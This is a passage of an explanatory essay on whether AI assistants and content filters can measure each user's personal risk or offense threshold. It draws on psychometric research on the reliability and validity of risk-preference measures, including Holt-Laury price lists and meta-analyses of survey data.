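# Can AI Systems Reliably Elicit How Much Risk or Offense Each User Will Accept?

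## What does a system need to know to set a threshold for one person?

Risk elicitation means finding out how much risk a person will accept. Economists and psychologists do it with questionnaires and choices between lotteries, and investment firms do it before they recommend a product. AI systems that act for a user or filter what a user sees give it a new use, because they can in principle set their level of caution separately for each person. To do this, a system needs a personal threshold, which is the level of estimated risk, or of severity for offensive content, above which it blocks an action, warns the user or asks first.

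*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a set of three papers from the research group Rethink Priorities, describes two travelers, Pat and Matt, who equally hate sitting in airports and equally hate missing flights. Pat still arrives three hours before departure and Matt one hour before. Suppose an AI assistant has to book a connecting flight for each of them and finds two itineraries, which come from a sample question in the same papers. The one with the long layover has a 40 percent chance of taking 14 hours and a 60 percent chance of taking 16. The one with the short layover has a 40 percent chance of taking 8 hours and a 60 percent chance of taking 20.

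Both itineraries take 15.2 hours on average. An assistant that knew only the odds and how much each traveler dislikes a lost hour would have no reason to prefer either itinerary, or to treat Pat and Matt differently. But Pat would want the long layover and Matt the short one. The assistant also needs to know their risk tolerance, meaning how much risk each is willing to accept. Clatterbuck and colleagues allow for another reading, in which Pat values the outcomes differently because she also dislikes the worry. On either reading, the assistant has to learn something about Pat that her ranking of journey times does not contain.

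### The threshold rule

Let *s* stand for the system's estimate of the risk of an action and *t* for the user's threshold. The system goes ahead only if *s* ≤ *t*.

For the short layover, the chance *s* of the 20-hour journey is 0.6. If we treat the long layover as a certain 15.2 hours, the short one saves 7.2 hours if it works and adds 4.8 if it fails. A traveler who cares only about the average accepts the short layover as long as (1 − *s*) × 7.2 is at least *s* × 4.8, which simplifies to *s* ≤ 0.6. That traveler's threshold *t* is therefore 0.6, and the short layover is exactly at the limit. Pat's threshold is lower, say 0.3, and Matt's is higher, say 0.7. The assistant can calculate the 0.6 threshold from a timetable, but it needs information about Pat to work out how far below that Pat's threshold is.

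Most people are probably more like Pat than Matt. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a lottery experiment by the economists Holt and Laury in which 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk averse, depending on the condition, and only 6 to 15 percent sought risk.

The same arithmetic shows that a threshold depends on the decision as well as the person. If the short layover could save only one hour but still add 4.8, even the traveler who cares only about averages would refuse any risk above about 0.17. A system therefore needs an estimate of Pat's general caution, from which it can derive a threshold for each decision, rather than one stored threshold for all of them.

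A content filter follows the same rule. Suppose a classifier rates the severity of an insult at 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter shows the insult to a user whose threshold is 0.5 and hides it from a user whose threshold is 0.2. Here *t* is the user's offense tolerance, meaning how severe insulting, hateful, sexual or violent content can be before the user wants it hidden. A content slider lets the user set *t* directly. The filter's threshold is harder to set for two reasons. There is no timetable to provide a neutral starting value, so *t* has to come entirely from the user or from a default. And many people mind slurs far more than swearing, so the filter may need a sensitivity profile, which is a stored set of thresholds, one for each kind of content.

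Suppose Pat gets the short layover and lands after 20 hours. The assistant may have put the chance of failure at 0.2 when it was really 0.6, which is an error in *s*. Or it may have had the chance right but wrongly treated Pat as someone like Matt, which is an error in *t*. The booking is the same in both cases, but correcting the first error requires better data on delays, while correcting the second requires better knowledge of Pat. There may also have been no error, since a traveler who accepts risks of up to 0.3 will sometimes miss a connection. The rest of the discussion concerns *t*.

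Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, designed an experiment around this distinction. They gave 100 people and six large language models three tasks, which were steering a drone through wind, sorting emergency patients by urgency, and dividing money among investments. In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100, and the researchers sorted their decisions into five categories, from most cautious to most aggressive. The researchers then fitted a curve relating decisions to perceived danger. If two participants both rate the danger at 70 but act differently, they have different risk attitudes. If they would act alike at 70 but one rates the same situation at 40, they differ in perception. The drone task separates the two less clearly because the models rated the danger after the flight, when they could look back at how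 it had gone.

The human participants ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while the six models clustered near the human average. Some of that contrast is expected, because six cases nearly always cover a narrower range than a hundred do. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may differ. But if the pattern holds, an assistant that acts on its model's built-in attitude will treat Pat and Matt the same way, which won't suit either of them.

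Some designs instead make *s* depend on the user. *PSG-Agent* (2025), a proposed safety layer for AI agents, computes an action's risk from a user profile that includes profession, health and risk tolerance, so the same action can count as harmless for one person and unsafe for another. Including health makes sense because a missed connection is more dangerous for someone carrying a limited supply of medication. Including risk tolerance in the same number is more doubtful because, when a decision turns out badly, the developer can't tell whether the system misjudged the danger or the user's tolerance for it.

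### Tolerance, capacity and perception

The traveler with the medication has a low risk capacity, which is different from a low risk tolerance. Risk capacity is how much loss or harm a person could bear without serious damage. Klement (2018), in *Risk Profiling and Tolerance*, a collection for investment advisers, ties it to objective circumstances such as income, wealth and the time until the investor needs the money. Risk tolerance is a person's willingness to take risk, which depends on temperament and on how much a loss would hurt emotionally. Morningstar's *What's the difference between risk tolerance and risk capacity?* describes two cases where they conflict. A 23-year-old who remembers her parents' worries during the financial crisis picks a conservative retirement fund, although she has decades to recover from any fall. A couple in their thirties feel comfortable with the market,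 although they hope to buy a home by the end of the year and need the money for the down payment.

Risk perception, how risky a person believes an option to be, can vary separately from tolerance and capacity. Suppose an assistant asks Matt and Pat whether they are happy with a 50-minute connection. Matt is flying to a job interview that he cannot reschedule. His tolerance is high, his capacity on this trip is low, and he believes the connection is safe because he has made it twice before. Pat is on her way to a long holiday with nothing planned for the first two days. She has low tolerance and plenty of capacity, and she overestimates the danger because she once spent a night on an airport floor. Matt will say yes and Pat will say no, and all three quantities will have shaped each answer.

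Weber, Weber and Nosić (2013), in *Who Takes Risks When and Why*, show that people's perception of risk can change while their tolerance for it stays stable. Every three months from September 2008 to June 2009, during the financial crisis, they asked British customers of Barclays' online brokerage to divide an imaginary £100,000 between the stock market and a safe asset paying 4 percent. The average share in stocks fell from 56.0 percent to 46.5 percent by March, then rose to 53.5 percent in June. The investors' descriptions of their own attitude to risk stayed stable on average, though individuals may have changed in opposite directions. Their perception of the market's risk and the returns they expected did change, and these changes explained the shifts in investment better than changes in stated attitude did. A system that inferred tolerance from the choices alone would have concluded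 that the investors became more cautious over the winter and bolder again by summer. The finding fits an earlier one in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale* (2002), which attributes differences in risk taking to differences in perceived risks and benefits rather than in attitudes toward the perceived risk.

Weber and Klement point out in *Risk Tolerance and Circumstances* that people use the term "risk tolerance" in different ways. Some mean the stable trait, and others mean the trait together with the effect of current circumstances on it. Readers of this literature should therefore check each author's definitions.

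The three quantities call for different responses from an assistant. If Matt misjudges his chance of making the connection, the assistant can tell him the real odds. If he must not miss the interview, the assistant has reason to lower the threshold for this trip, or at least to ask him about it. His tolerance is the only one of the three that he alone can decide, and the only one that requires the assistant to measure a preference.

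### What makes a measurement good enough

Suppose the assistant asks every new user to rate, from 0 to 10, their willingness to take risks when traveling. Each answer reflects the person's actual tolerance plus some noise from mood, haste or a different reading of the question. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores between people that is not due to noise. If the scores have a variance of 4 and noise contributes 1, the reliability is 0.75.

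Nobody can observe the noise directly, so researchers often ask the same people the same question twice. The correlation between the two sets of scores is called the test-retest correlation. It is 1 if everyone keeps exactly the same relative position, and 0 if the first score doesn't help predict the second. It estimates reliability only if people's tolerance stayed the same between the two tests, because a low correlation can mean either that the question is noisy or that people changed their minds.

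Even a high retest correlation doesn't show that a person's answers are stable enough to set a threshold, because it ignores shifts that everyone shares. If every user answered two points higher the second time, the correlation would be 1. A researcher could still tell whether Pat is more cautious than Matt, but an assistant relying on the new answers would book tighter connections for everyone, including Pat.

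Validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is supposed to. Convergent validity is how closely measures meant to capture the same thing agree, for instance whether users with high ratings also pick the short layover in a sample choice. Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts what people later do, such as which connections they book when they plan a trip themselves.

A measure can be highly reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the assistant counts how many flights each user has missed in the past five years instead of asking the question. The count will be the same on every reading, so its reliability is nearly perfect. But a careful consultant who flies every week will miss more flights than a reckless person who flies once a year, so the count mostly measures how often people travel. In finance, Klement writes that advisers all too often encounter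 questionnaires that are meant to measure risk tolerance but actually measure risk capacity. Questions about age, income and savings get steady answers, and two questionnaires built on them will give similar results, so neither a retest nor a comparison between the two would expose the problem, though a comparison with behavior might. By Klement's account, standard questionnaires typically explain less than 15 percent of the variation in how much investors hold in risky assets, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.4.

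Poor reliability limits validity. A measure with random noise cannot correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. If its reliability is 0.49, its correlation with later behavior can be at most 0.7, however relevant the question is.

### A copy of the user, or a tool with fixed settings

How precise the measurement has to be depends on what kind of assistant the developer is building. On what Clatterbuck and colleagues call the proxy model, the AI agent represents its user and should copy the user's attitudes to risk, as an executor tries to do what the deceased would have wanted. On their off-the-shelf model, the agent is a tool for getting good results, and the developer sets its risk attitudes or keeps them within narrow limits. Their example of an off-the-shelf model is the short menu of retirement portfolios that many American employees choose from: conservative,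 moderate or aggressive, each with its past returns and worst loss. A travel company could likewise offer three assistants and publish the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports for each.

Many designs fall in between, and the paper lists seven degrees of developer control. An agent may copy its user completely, or copy the user within limits, which is also an option in adjustable AI safeguards. It may start from a default that the user can shift partway, or from the typical attitude of the user's demographic group. With still more control, the developer may offer a menu of fixed agents, fix the attitude separately for each domain, or give everyone the same one.

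The choice between the models depends partly on why risk attitudes matter to people. Suppose the assistant books Pat on the short layover against her inclination, the connection works, and she gets home seven hours early. If her caution is only a strategy for getting home at a reasonable hour, she has lost nothing. If she minds the gamble itself, the assistant has imposed a risk she did not accept, even though the connection worked. The first view favors the tool model, and the second favors the proxy model.

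Only the proxy needs a precise value of *t*, because every error in measuring the user becomes an error in the copy. If Pat's true threshold is 0.3 and the assistant sets it at 0.45, it will get every connection with a risk between those two numbers wrong. An off-the-shelf system only needs to place Pat in the right class. Clatterbuck and colleagues sketch one with five classes, based on a single question about general willingness to take risks. People who answer 0 or 1 get an agent that sends them to the airport six hours before an international flight, those who answer 4 to 6 get three hours, and those who answer 9 or 10 get one. Small errors matter only when they move someone into a different class. Answering 8 instead of 7 changes nothing, but answering 6 instead of 7 changes the recommended arrival from two hours before the flight to three. A menu can also let Pat look at the published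 records and choose for herself, so that the system doesn't need to score her at all.

The authors expect that matching people to ready-made classes may work better than learning each user's attitude from data alone, because the most trustworthy information about risk attitudes is coarse. They base this prediction on the measurement literature and present no experiment comparing the two approaches.

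Building the copy looks like the easier half of the proxy model. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tried to make six small language models choose between lotteries as a specified target person would. With the more effective of two training methods, the models made the target's choice in 85 to 98 percent of new cases. Putting up to 40 sample choices in the prompt did not help, though much larger models may do better. But the targets were mathematical functions with standard parameter values. Wang, Li and Chen assume that in practice a survey of the user would supply the target, and they did not test that step. The training also carried over unevenly. On a questionnaire covering five areas of life, the trained models differed most in their answers about money and much less in those about health, recreation, ethics and social life. A proxy that learned Pat's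 caution from her savings might therefore misjudge how much risk she would accept when booking a flight.

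## Do people give the same answer about risk twice, and do different measures agree?

Suppose Pat rates her willingness to take risks at 3 out of 10 when she sets up her travel assistant. The assistant can rely on that answer only if she would give a similar one next year and would score about the same if asked in another sensible way. Researchers have a lot of data on both conditions, mostly from surveying the same people repeatedly over many years.

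*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) combined 33 such surveys. Split by country, these gave 57 samples with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference, the paper's term for a person's appetite for risk.

The measures fall into three categories. Propensity measures are self-reports of willingness to take risks, like Pat's 3 out of 10. Frequency measures are self-reports of how often a person does risky things, such as how many times they drank alcohol in the past week. Behavioral measures are scores computed from choices in a task. In one task, people choose between lotteries. In another, they pump up a simulated balloon that earns more money as it grows but may burst.

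### Telling noise from change

The length of the gap between two interviews helps to show whether a low test-retest correlation comes from noise or from change. Random error lowers the correlation by the same amount whether the second interview comes after six months or ten years, while real change builds up with time. Bagaïni and colleagues therefore calculated 74,264 test-retest correlations over intervals of up to 20 years and fitted a curve to them. The curve gives the correlation to expect after *t* years:

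*r* = *rel* × (1 − *change* × (1 − *stab*ᵗ))

Here *rel* is the reliability, *change* is the share of reliable variance that comes from things that can change, and *stab* is how much of that changing part carries over from one year to the next. At *t* = 0 nobody has had time to change, so the curve starts at *rel*.

If reliability is 0.61, half of the reliable variance can change, and 80 percent of the changing part carries over each year, the expected correlation is 0.55 after one year, 0.40 after five and 0.31 after twenty. It never falls much further because the other half of the reliable variance is permanent. A mood that lasts a week counts as random error in this model, since the interviews in surveys of this kind are usually months or years apart.

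Reliability was 0.61 for propensity measures, 0.60 for frequency measures and only 0.25 for behavioral tasks. In this model, about three quarters of the variation in a typical task score is random error. The evidence on tasks is thinner, because only 1,674 of the correlations came from them, mostly over shorter intervals. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that measures with several items are generally much more reliable than measures with one. Tasks were still less reliable than self-reports, even though most of the tasks combine many choices and most of the self-reports consist of a single question.

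The reliability of frequency measures depended heavily on the subject, at 0.91 for smoking and 0.18 for ethical risks. Reliability varied much less for propensity measures, from 0.66 for recreation to 0.52 for work, and for tasks, from 0.33 for investment to 0.21 for insurance. Bagaïni and colleagues point out that frequency measures also reflect addiction and opportunity. People who own a car, for example, have more chances to drive dangerously. The high figure for smoking therefore doesn't mean that a count of cigarettes is an excellent measure of risk tolerance.

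The correlations fell substantially as the interval grew. They fell less for tasks than for self-reports because the task correlations were low to begin with. Answers to propensity questions and reports of drinking, smoking and drug use were most stable in middle age. The stability of task scores showed no clear pattern by age, and stability hardly differed between men and women on any type of measure. An assistant that stores its users' answers would therefore have reason to ask a 20-year-old again sooner than a 45-year-old.

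Bagaïni and colleagues also ran the same model on data about other psychological traits. Self-reported risk preference was somewhat less stable than the major personality traits and self-esteem. The tasks were less reliable than every other measure in the comparison, including self-reports of mood.

### Different measures place the same person differently

Bagaïni and colleagues tested whether measures agree by correlating people's answers to different measures in the same survey round. The average correlation was 0.17, so one score accounts for about 3 percent of the variance in another.

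Propensity measures agreed best with one another, with an average correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.21 among frequency measures and 0.20 among behavioral measures. Correlations between categories were lower, averaging 0.15 between propensity and behavioral measures, 0.06 between propensity and frequency measures, and 0.02 between frequency and behavioral measures.

Some of this disagreement is to be expected, because many pairs of measures differ in subject as well as method. For example, a heavy smoker may avoid risk with her money and keep it all in a savings account. Whether two measures concerned the same area of life explained 11.2 percent of the variance in how well they agreed, and whether they belonged to the same category explained another 7.5 percent.

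Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that noise is the main cause of the rest. If it were, pairs of reliable measures should agree much better than pairs of unreliable ones, but a pair's average reliability explained less than 1 percent of the variance in agreement.

The surveys in this meta-analysis differed in their questions and populations. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) instead gave the same 39 measures to 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin, who each spent a day completing them: 22 propensity, 8 frequency and 9 behavioral. After the researchers controlled for age, sex and study center, the propensity and behavioral measures had an average correlation of 0.06. The behavioral measures hardly agreed with one another either, with an average correlation of 0.08.

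The researchers also ranked all participants from most to least risk-taking on each measure, then averaged each person's ranks. If the measures agree, a bold person ranks near the top on all of them and so has an average near the top, but if they disagree, almost everyone's average is near the middle. For the behavioral measures, the averages bunched in the middle almost as tightly as random rankings would. In another 2017 paper from the same group, Pedroni and colleagues found that lottery tasks also ranked the same people differently. An assistant that estimated Pat's tolerance from a lottery game could therefore reach a different estimate if its developer had picked a different game.

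The self-reports had more in common. Frey and colleagues fitted a model in which each score can reflect a general factor, a narrower factor shared with similar measures, and a part specific to that measure. They call the general factor *R*, by analogy with *g*, the general factor of intelligence. *R* contributed substantially to several propensity and frequency measures but very little to the behavioral ones. It was also stable over six months. When 109 of the participants repeated the measures, their *R* scores correlated at 0.85 with their earlier ones, compared with averages of 0.68 for single propensity measures and 0.46 for behavioral measures.

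*R* is still a modest factor. All the factors together explained 31 percent of the variance in the 39 measures, and *R* accounted for 61 percent of that, or about 19 percent of the total. A comparable model explains about 50 percent of the variance in intelligence tests. The narrower factors corresponded to areas such as health, finance, recreation, traffic and work. So Pat probably has a general level of caution, but she may be much more or less cautious in any one area.

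### A stable trait, or an answer constructed on the spot?

In *Risk Preference*, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) ask whether a person's attitude to risk is nearly as stable as intelligence or closer to a passing emotional state. The results from Basel and Berlin can be interpreted in two ways.

One explanation is that people have a lasting level of risk tolerance but tasks measure it badly. This might happen because lotteries require some skill with numbers, the sums are usually small, and a tightly structured task may leave little room for people's usual tendencies. A task also records only what someone does in one session, while a person answering a general question can draw on years of memories.

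Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on impulsivity, a related trait, which found that self-reports correlate at about 0.5 with the judgments of people who know the person, while tasks correlate with those judgments at only about 0.1. They use this evidence to answer the objection that self-reports agree only because people repeat the same picture of themselves. Friends and relatives may have absorbed some of that picture, but they have also watched the person behave.

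The other reading is that people often have no stored preference to report and instead construct one when asked, based on the layout of the options, cues in the instructions and their state at that moment. If so, tasks that differ in these respects will produce different preferences, and better measurement won't make them converge. Friedman and colleagues wondered "whether the failure to find stable results is the result" after reviewing decades of attempts to estimate risk preferences from choices (quoted in Bokern, Linde and colleagues, 2023, *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*).

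Frey and colleagues found some evidence that noise is not the whole explanation. If each lottery task measured a stable trait plus random error, combining several tasks should cancel much of the error and give a more stable score. But the factor that the lottery tasks shared was not substantially more stable over six months than the tasks themselves. They suggest that the factor may capture a temporary state.

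They combine the two readings, attributing the self-reports to a trait and the task results to constructed preferences. But a stable answer could also be constructed. If Pat thinks of the same missed flight and the same sensible savings account whenever someone asks how she feels about risk, she will say 3 every year, whether or not a general tolerance guides her choices. A retest can't distinguish a trait from a constructed answer that stays the same. The difference matters to an assistant because a trait should carry over to decisions Pat has never faced, such as how much freedom to give a piece of software, while a constructed answer may not.

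### Does correcting for noise restore agreement?

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, argue that researchers who ignore random error can reach badly wrong conclusions about how behaviors relate. Their correction requires two versions of each measure, such as two sets of lottery choices with different sums. If the errors in the two versions are independent, researchers can use what the versions have in common to estimate how strongly two measures would correlate without the error. In a sample of 819 students, the correlations among four measures of risk preference ranged from 0.13 to 0.47 before the correction and from 0.19 to 0.71 after it.

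Bokern and colleagues applied the method to 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people. They used three kinds of price list, in which people make a series of choices between two lotteries. The method raised the correlations among these lists from 0.29–0.45 to 0.60–0.88. It raised the correlations between choice tasks and self-reports less, from 0.07–0.26 to 0.11–0.39.

The assumption of independent errors is weakest for the tasks. Participants answered the self-report questions in two separate survey rounds, but they completed both versions of a task in the same round. A misunderstanding or a mood that lasted through the session would therefore count as preference.

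The 2025 data allow a rough version of the same correction. The highest correlation that two noisy measures can reach is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Dividing the average correlation by this ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without random error.

| Measures compared | Average correlation | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propensity with propensity | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
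| Frequency with frequency | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Behavioral with behavioral | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Propensity with behavioral | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Propensity with frequency | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Frequency with behavioral | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

Among behavioral measures, the correction supports Gillen and colleagues, since noise could account for most of the disagreement. However, the figure of 0.80 is uncertain because a small error in a reliability as low as 0.25 changes the result a great deal. Frey and colleagues cite advice to correct only measures with reliabilities of at least 0.7. The correction may also overstate how well the tasks agree. People usually complete several tasks in one session and in the same mood, which raises the correlation between the tasks, but the model treats a passing mood as error.

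Most of the disagreement between categories remains after correcting for noise. Even without noise, propensity and behavioral measures would correlate at only about 0.4, close to the top of the range that Bokern and colleagues found. Propensity and frequency measures would correlate at about 0.1, although both are fairly reliable. Frequency measures are among the most reliable but agree poorly with everything else, which helps explain why reliability had so little to do with agreement across the whole data set. Frey and colleagues also corrected their correlations for noise, and the gap between tasks and self-reports remained.

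Gillen and colleagues are probably right that tasks have more in common than the raw correlations suggest. But a developer could not replace a question about willingness to take risks with a lottery game, because the two would measure different things however many rounds the user played.

### What the general risk question predicts

If measures disagree this much, the developer needs a reason to prefer one, and the most useful reason is that it predicts behavior. The best-studied candidate is the general risk question, in which people rate how willing they are to take risks in general, from 0 ("not at all willing") to 10 ("very willing"). Clatterbuck and colleagues based their five classes of assistant on a similar question.

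In *Individual Risk Attitudes* (2009, final version 2011), Dohmen, Falk and colleagues analyzed the answers of about 22,000 adults in Germany. The most common answer was 5, and about 7 percent of people chose 0. To check the answers against choices about money, the researchers had interviewers visit another 450 people at home. These people answered the question and then, more than 20 minutes and 85 questions later, chose between an even chance of winning €300 and various guaranteed sums. One in seven was paid real money based on one of their choices. People who described themselves as more willing to take risks tended to require a larger guaranteed sum to give up the gamble, even after the researchers controlled for many personal characteristics.

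In the large sample, the general question also predicted whether people held stocks, worked for themselves, played sports and smoked. Questions about a specific area were better at predicting behavior in that area. For example, willingness to take risks with one's health was the best predictor of smoking. In a 2005 version of the paper, Dohmen and colleagues reported that the general question predicted all the behaviors they examined, but a standard lottery measure did not predict all of them.

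The behaviors in the German survey were also self-reported, which might inflate the link if people like to sound consistent. Bokern and colleagues avoided this problem for most outcomes by using official Dutch records of savings, investments, debt and self-employment. The remaining outcomes came from two survey questions about following COVID-19 rules. Each of the four self-report questions they tested predicted at least six of the seven outcomes, while no task predicted more than three. The tasks did slightly better among the 1,114 participants who understood them best, but still worse than the self-reports.

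These links are easy to detect across thousands of people but weak for any one person. In the Dutch data, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the general question, or about two points on the scale, were 5 percentage points more likely to own stocks or bonds. About 30 percent of the participants' households owned some. If Pat answers 3 and Matt answers 7, Matt is only about 10 percentage points more likely to own any, other things being equal, and each of them probably owns none. These estimates correct for noise in the answers, so the raw answers would separate the two even less.

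A question about personal finances had roughly twice the effect on investment, 11 points, and a question about career best predicted self-employment. A travel assistant would probably do better to ask Pat about travel than about risk in general, though neither research team studied travel.

### Tolerance after the 2008 financial crisis

Most of the evidence so far consists of correlations, which miss any shift that everyone shares, such as one a crisis can cause. *Time Varying Risk Aversion* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2017) uses data on 666 clients of a large Italian bank who answered the same questions in the summer of 2007 and in June 2009. When asked how much financial risk they would take for a higher return, 16 percent chose "low return and no risk" in 2007 and 43 percent did in 2009.

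The answers to that question could reflect a change in risk perception too, so the researchers also asked about an imaginary gamble with fixed odds. One of two doors hid €10,000 and the other hid nothing, but clients could take a guaranteed sum instead. The gamble is worth €5,000 on average, and the amount clients would give up from that average in return for certainty rose from €1,000 to €2,500. Since the odds were the same in both years, a gloomier view of the stock market cannot directly explain the rise.

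Only 666 of the 1,541 clients the researchers contacted in 2009 took part again, but their answers about risk in 2007 had been much the same as those of the clients who dropped out. Clients who had lost nothing also became much more cautious, so loss of wealth doesn't explain the whole shift either. Fear of losing income doesn't fully explain it, because retired people on public pensions and public employees with secure jobs changed at least as much as everyone else.

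Guiso and colleagues suspect that fear was responsible. In a separate experiment, students who watched five minutes of a horror film then demanded a 27 percent larger premium to accept a gamble than students who had not seen it. The whole effect came from those who disliked horror films. The experiment shows that fear can change the measure by a large amount, but not that fear changed it for the bank's clients.

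Weber and colleagues followed British investors through the same crisis and found that their reported attitudes to risk were stable. Guiso and colleagues plausibly suggest that this survey may have missed the largest change because it began in September 2008, when the crisis was already under way. If so, an assistant that first questions its users during a crisis may record unusual caution as normal for them.

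The Italian data also show how hard it is to tell which individuals have changed. Both measures shifted sharply on average, but the change in a client's answer to one correlated at only 0.12 with the change in their answer to the other. In 2009 the researchers also asked clients directly whether they had become more cautious, and 53 percent said they were a bit or a lot more cautious. These replies correlated at 0.12 with the change on the question about risk and return, and at 0.07 with the change on the gamble. After a crash, a financial assistant would have good reason to think that its users as a group had become more cautious, and to ask them all again. It would be much less certain whether Pat in particular had changed, and by how much, even if it compared her old and new answers.

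## How much does the way a question is asked change the answer?

People give different answers about risk when the question changes, even if nothing else does, just as their answers to the same questions changed during the financial crisis. Pat's assistant could ask her to choose between lotteries, to name the largest loss she could stand, or to say at what level of risk she would refuse. With each method, details that seem harmless, such as which option is listed first, affect the threshold the assistant arrives at.

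### The Holt and Laury price list

Clatterbuck and colleagues consider price lists as one way to learn users' risk attitudes for AI agents. The best-known list, from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), has ten rows. In each row, people choose between a safer lottery that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of winning the higher prize is the same for both lotteries in a row, and it rises from 10 percent in row 1 to 100 percent in row 10.

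In row 5, the safer lottery pays 0.5 × $2.00 + 0.5 × $1.60 = $1.80 on average, and the riskier one pays 0.5 × $3.85 + 0.5 × $0.10, or about $1.98. Someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the safer lottery in the first four rows and switches at row 5, while a more cautious person switches later.

To turn the switch into a number, Holt and Laury assume that a prize of *x* dollars has a value to the person of

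*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the degree of risk aversion. It is zero for someone who cares only about averages, positive for a cautious person and negative for a risk seeker. If *r* is 0.5, the person ranks lotteries by the average square root of their prizes. In row 6 that average is 1.35 for the safer lottery and 1.30 for the riskier one, so this person still plays safe. In row 7 the figures are 1.37 and 1.47, so the person switches. Every *r* between 0.41 and 0.68 leads to a switch at row 7, which means that the list gives a range rather than a single value.

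| Row | Chance of higher prize | Average advantage of safer lottery | *r* if the person switches here | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.17 | below −0.95 | 1% (with row 2) |
| 2 | 20% | $0.83 | below −0.95 | see row 1 |
| 3 | 30% | $0.50 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% |
| 4 | 40% | $0.16 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% |
| 5 | 50% | −$0.18 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% |
| 6 | 60% | −$0.51 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% |
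| 7 | 70% | −$0.85 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% |
| 8 | 80% | −$1.18 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% |
| 9 | 90% | −$1.52 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% |
| 10 or never | 100% | −$1.85 | above 1.37 | 1% |

The shares come from choices made for real payment at these low stakes. Some people switched back and forth between the lotteries (28 of 212 the first time they saw the list), so Holt and Laury classified everyone by their total number of safe choices.

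### One slip, or a different set of rows

Suppose Pat really prefers the safe option in five rows. The middle of her range for *r* is then 0.28, and she would value an even chance of winning $100 at about $38. If she ticks the wrong box in row 6, she makes six safe choices, the middle of her range becomes about 0.55, and the gamble appears to be worth only $22 to her.

The scoring rule can greatly increase the effect of a slip. Suppose Pat ticks the riskier lottery in row 1 by mistake and answers the rest as she intended. Counting her safe choices gives four, which is risk neutral. A system that scores her by her first risky choice would put her *r* below −0.95, which Holt and Laury label "highly risk loving".

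The choice of rows matters most for people who answer carelessly. A user who flips a coin for every row expresses no preference, but will make five safe choices on average and look slightly cautious. If the developer drops the last three rows to save time, that user will average 3.5 safe choices, which corresponds to an *r* of about −0.15, on the border of risk seeking. If the developer instead drops the first three rows and assumes that everyone would have played safe there, the same user gets an *r* of about 0.68, on the border of "very risk averse".

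### When confusion looks like risk tolerance

People who struggle with numbers probably make more of these errors, so a badly chosen list can make their confusion look like an attitude to risk. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) describes an experiment by Andersson, Holm, Tyran and Wengström that fits this explanation. People with lower cognitive ability appeared more cautious than others when 80 percent of the possible answers indicated risk aversion, and less cautious when 50 percent did. Random errors pull scores toward the middle of the list. Since most people are somewhat cautious, a list whose middle is neutral makes error-prone people look less cautious than they are.

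Two meta-analyses reach different conclusions about whether cognitive ability is related to risk aversion. Lilleholt combined 97 samples with 90,723 people who chose between gains, and found that people with higher cognitive ability were slightly less risk averse. Lilleholt found no such relationship for losses or for gambles that mixed gains and losses. None of the features Lilleholt tested, including the make-up of the task, consistently explained the differences in results. Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, analyzed 62 effects from 30 studies and found no credible link between ability and risk aversion. They attribute the apparent links to tasks in which errors look like preferences, and write that in most tasks errors look like risk seeking.

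The experiment is better evidence here than either meta-analysis because changing the list reversed the relationship. A real difference in attitude would not reverse when the number of cautious options changed. An assistant that relies on such a list could therefore give its boldest settings to users who simply found the questions confusing.

### Hypothetical and real stakes

Holt and Laury also gave people the same choices with all prizes multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. People became much more cautious when the larger prizes were real, but answered much as they had for a few dollars when the prizes were hypothetical. At the highest stakes, the riskier lottery paid either $346.50 or $9. The 18 people who faced these stakes made an average of 5.3 safe choices when the money was hypothetical and 7.2 when it was real. Six of them avoided any chance of ending up with $9.

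At 20 times the original prizes, 93 people made choices for both hypothetical and real money. With real money, 44 were more cautious, 42 made the same number of safe choices, and 7 were less cautious. People who imagine a large gamble tend to underestimate how cautious they would be if they faced it.

The design had a flaw, however, because everyone who faced the large real prizes had already completed the low-stakes list. Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, tested whether this mattered, using 178 people and prizes ten times the original size. They estimated an average *r* of 0.37 for the small prizes. For the larger prizes, it was 0.74 among people who had done the small list first, but 0.57 among people who saw only the large one. Nearly half of the apparent effect of the stakes came from the earlier list.

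In a 2005 reply, Holt and Laury gave new groups of students one list each. Raising the prizes twentyfold increased the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7 with real money, but only from 5.6 to 5.7 with hypothetical money. The main finding therefore holds despite the objection, though it is limited because the sums were at most a few hundred dollars and nobody could lose their own money.

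The experiments suggest that an assistant should not take a user's answer about an imaginary large loss at face value. But paid lotteries are not necessarily the best way to set a threshold. In the Dutch data described earlier, unpaid questions about willingness to take risks predicted behavior better than paid tasks did.

### Gains, losses and other frames

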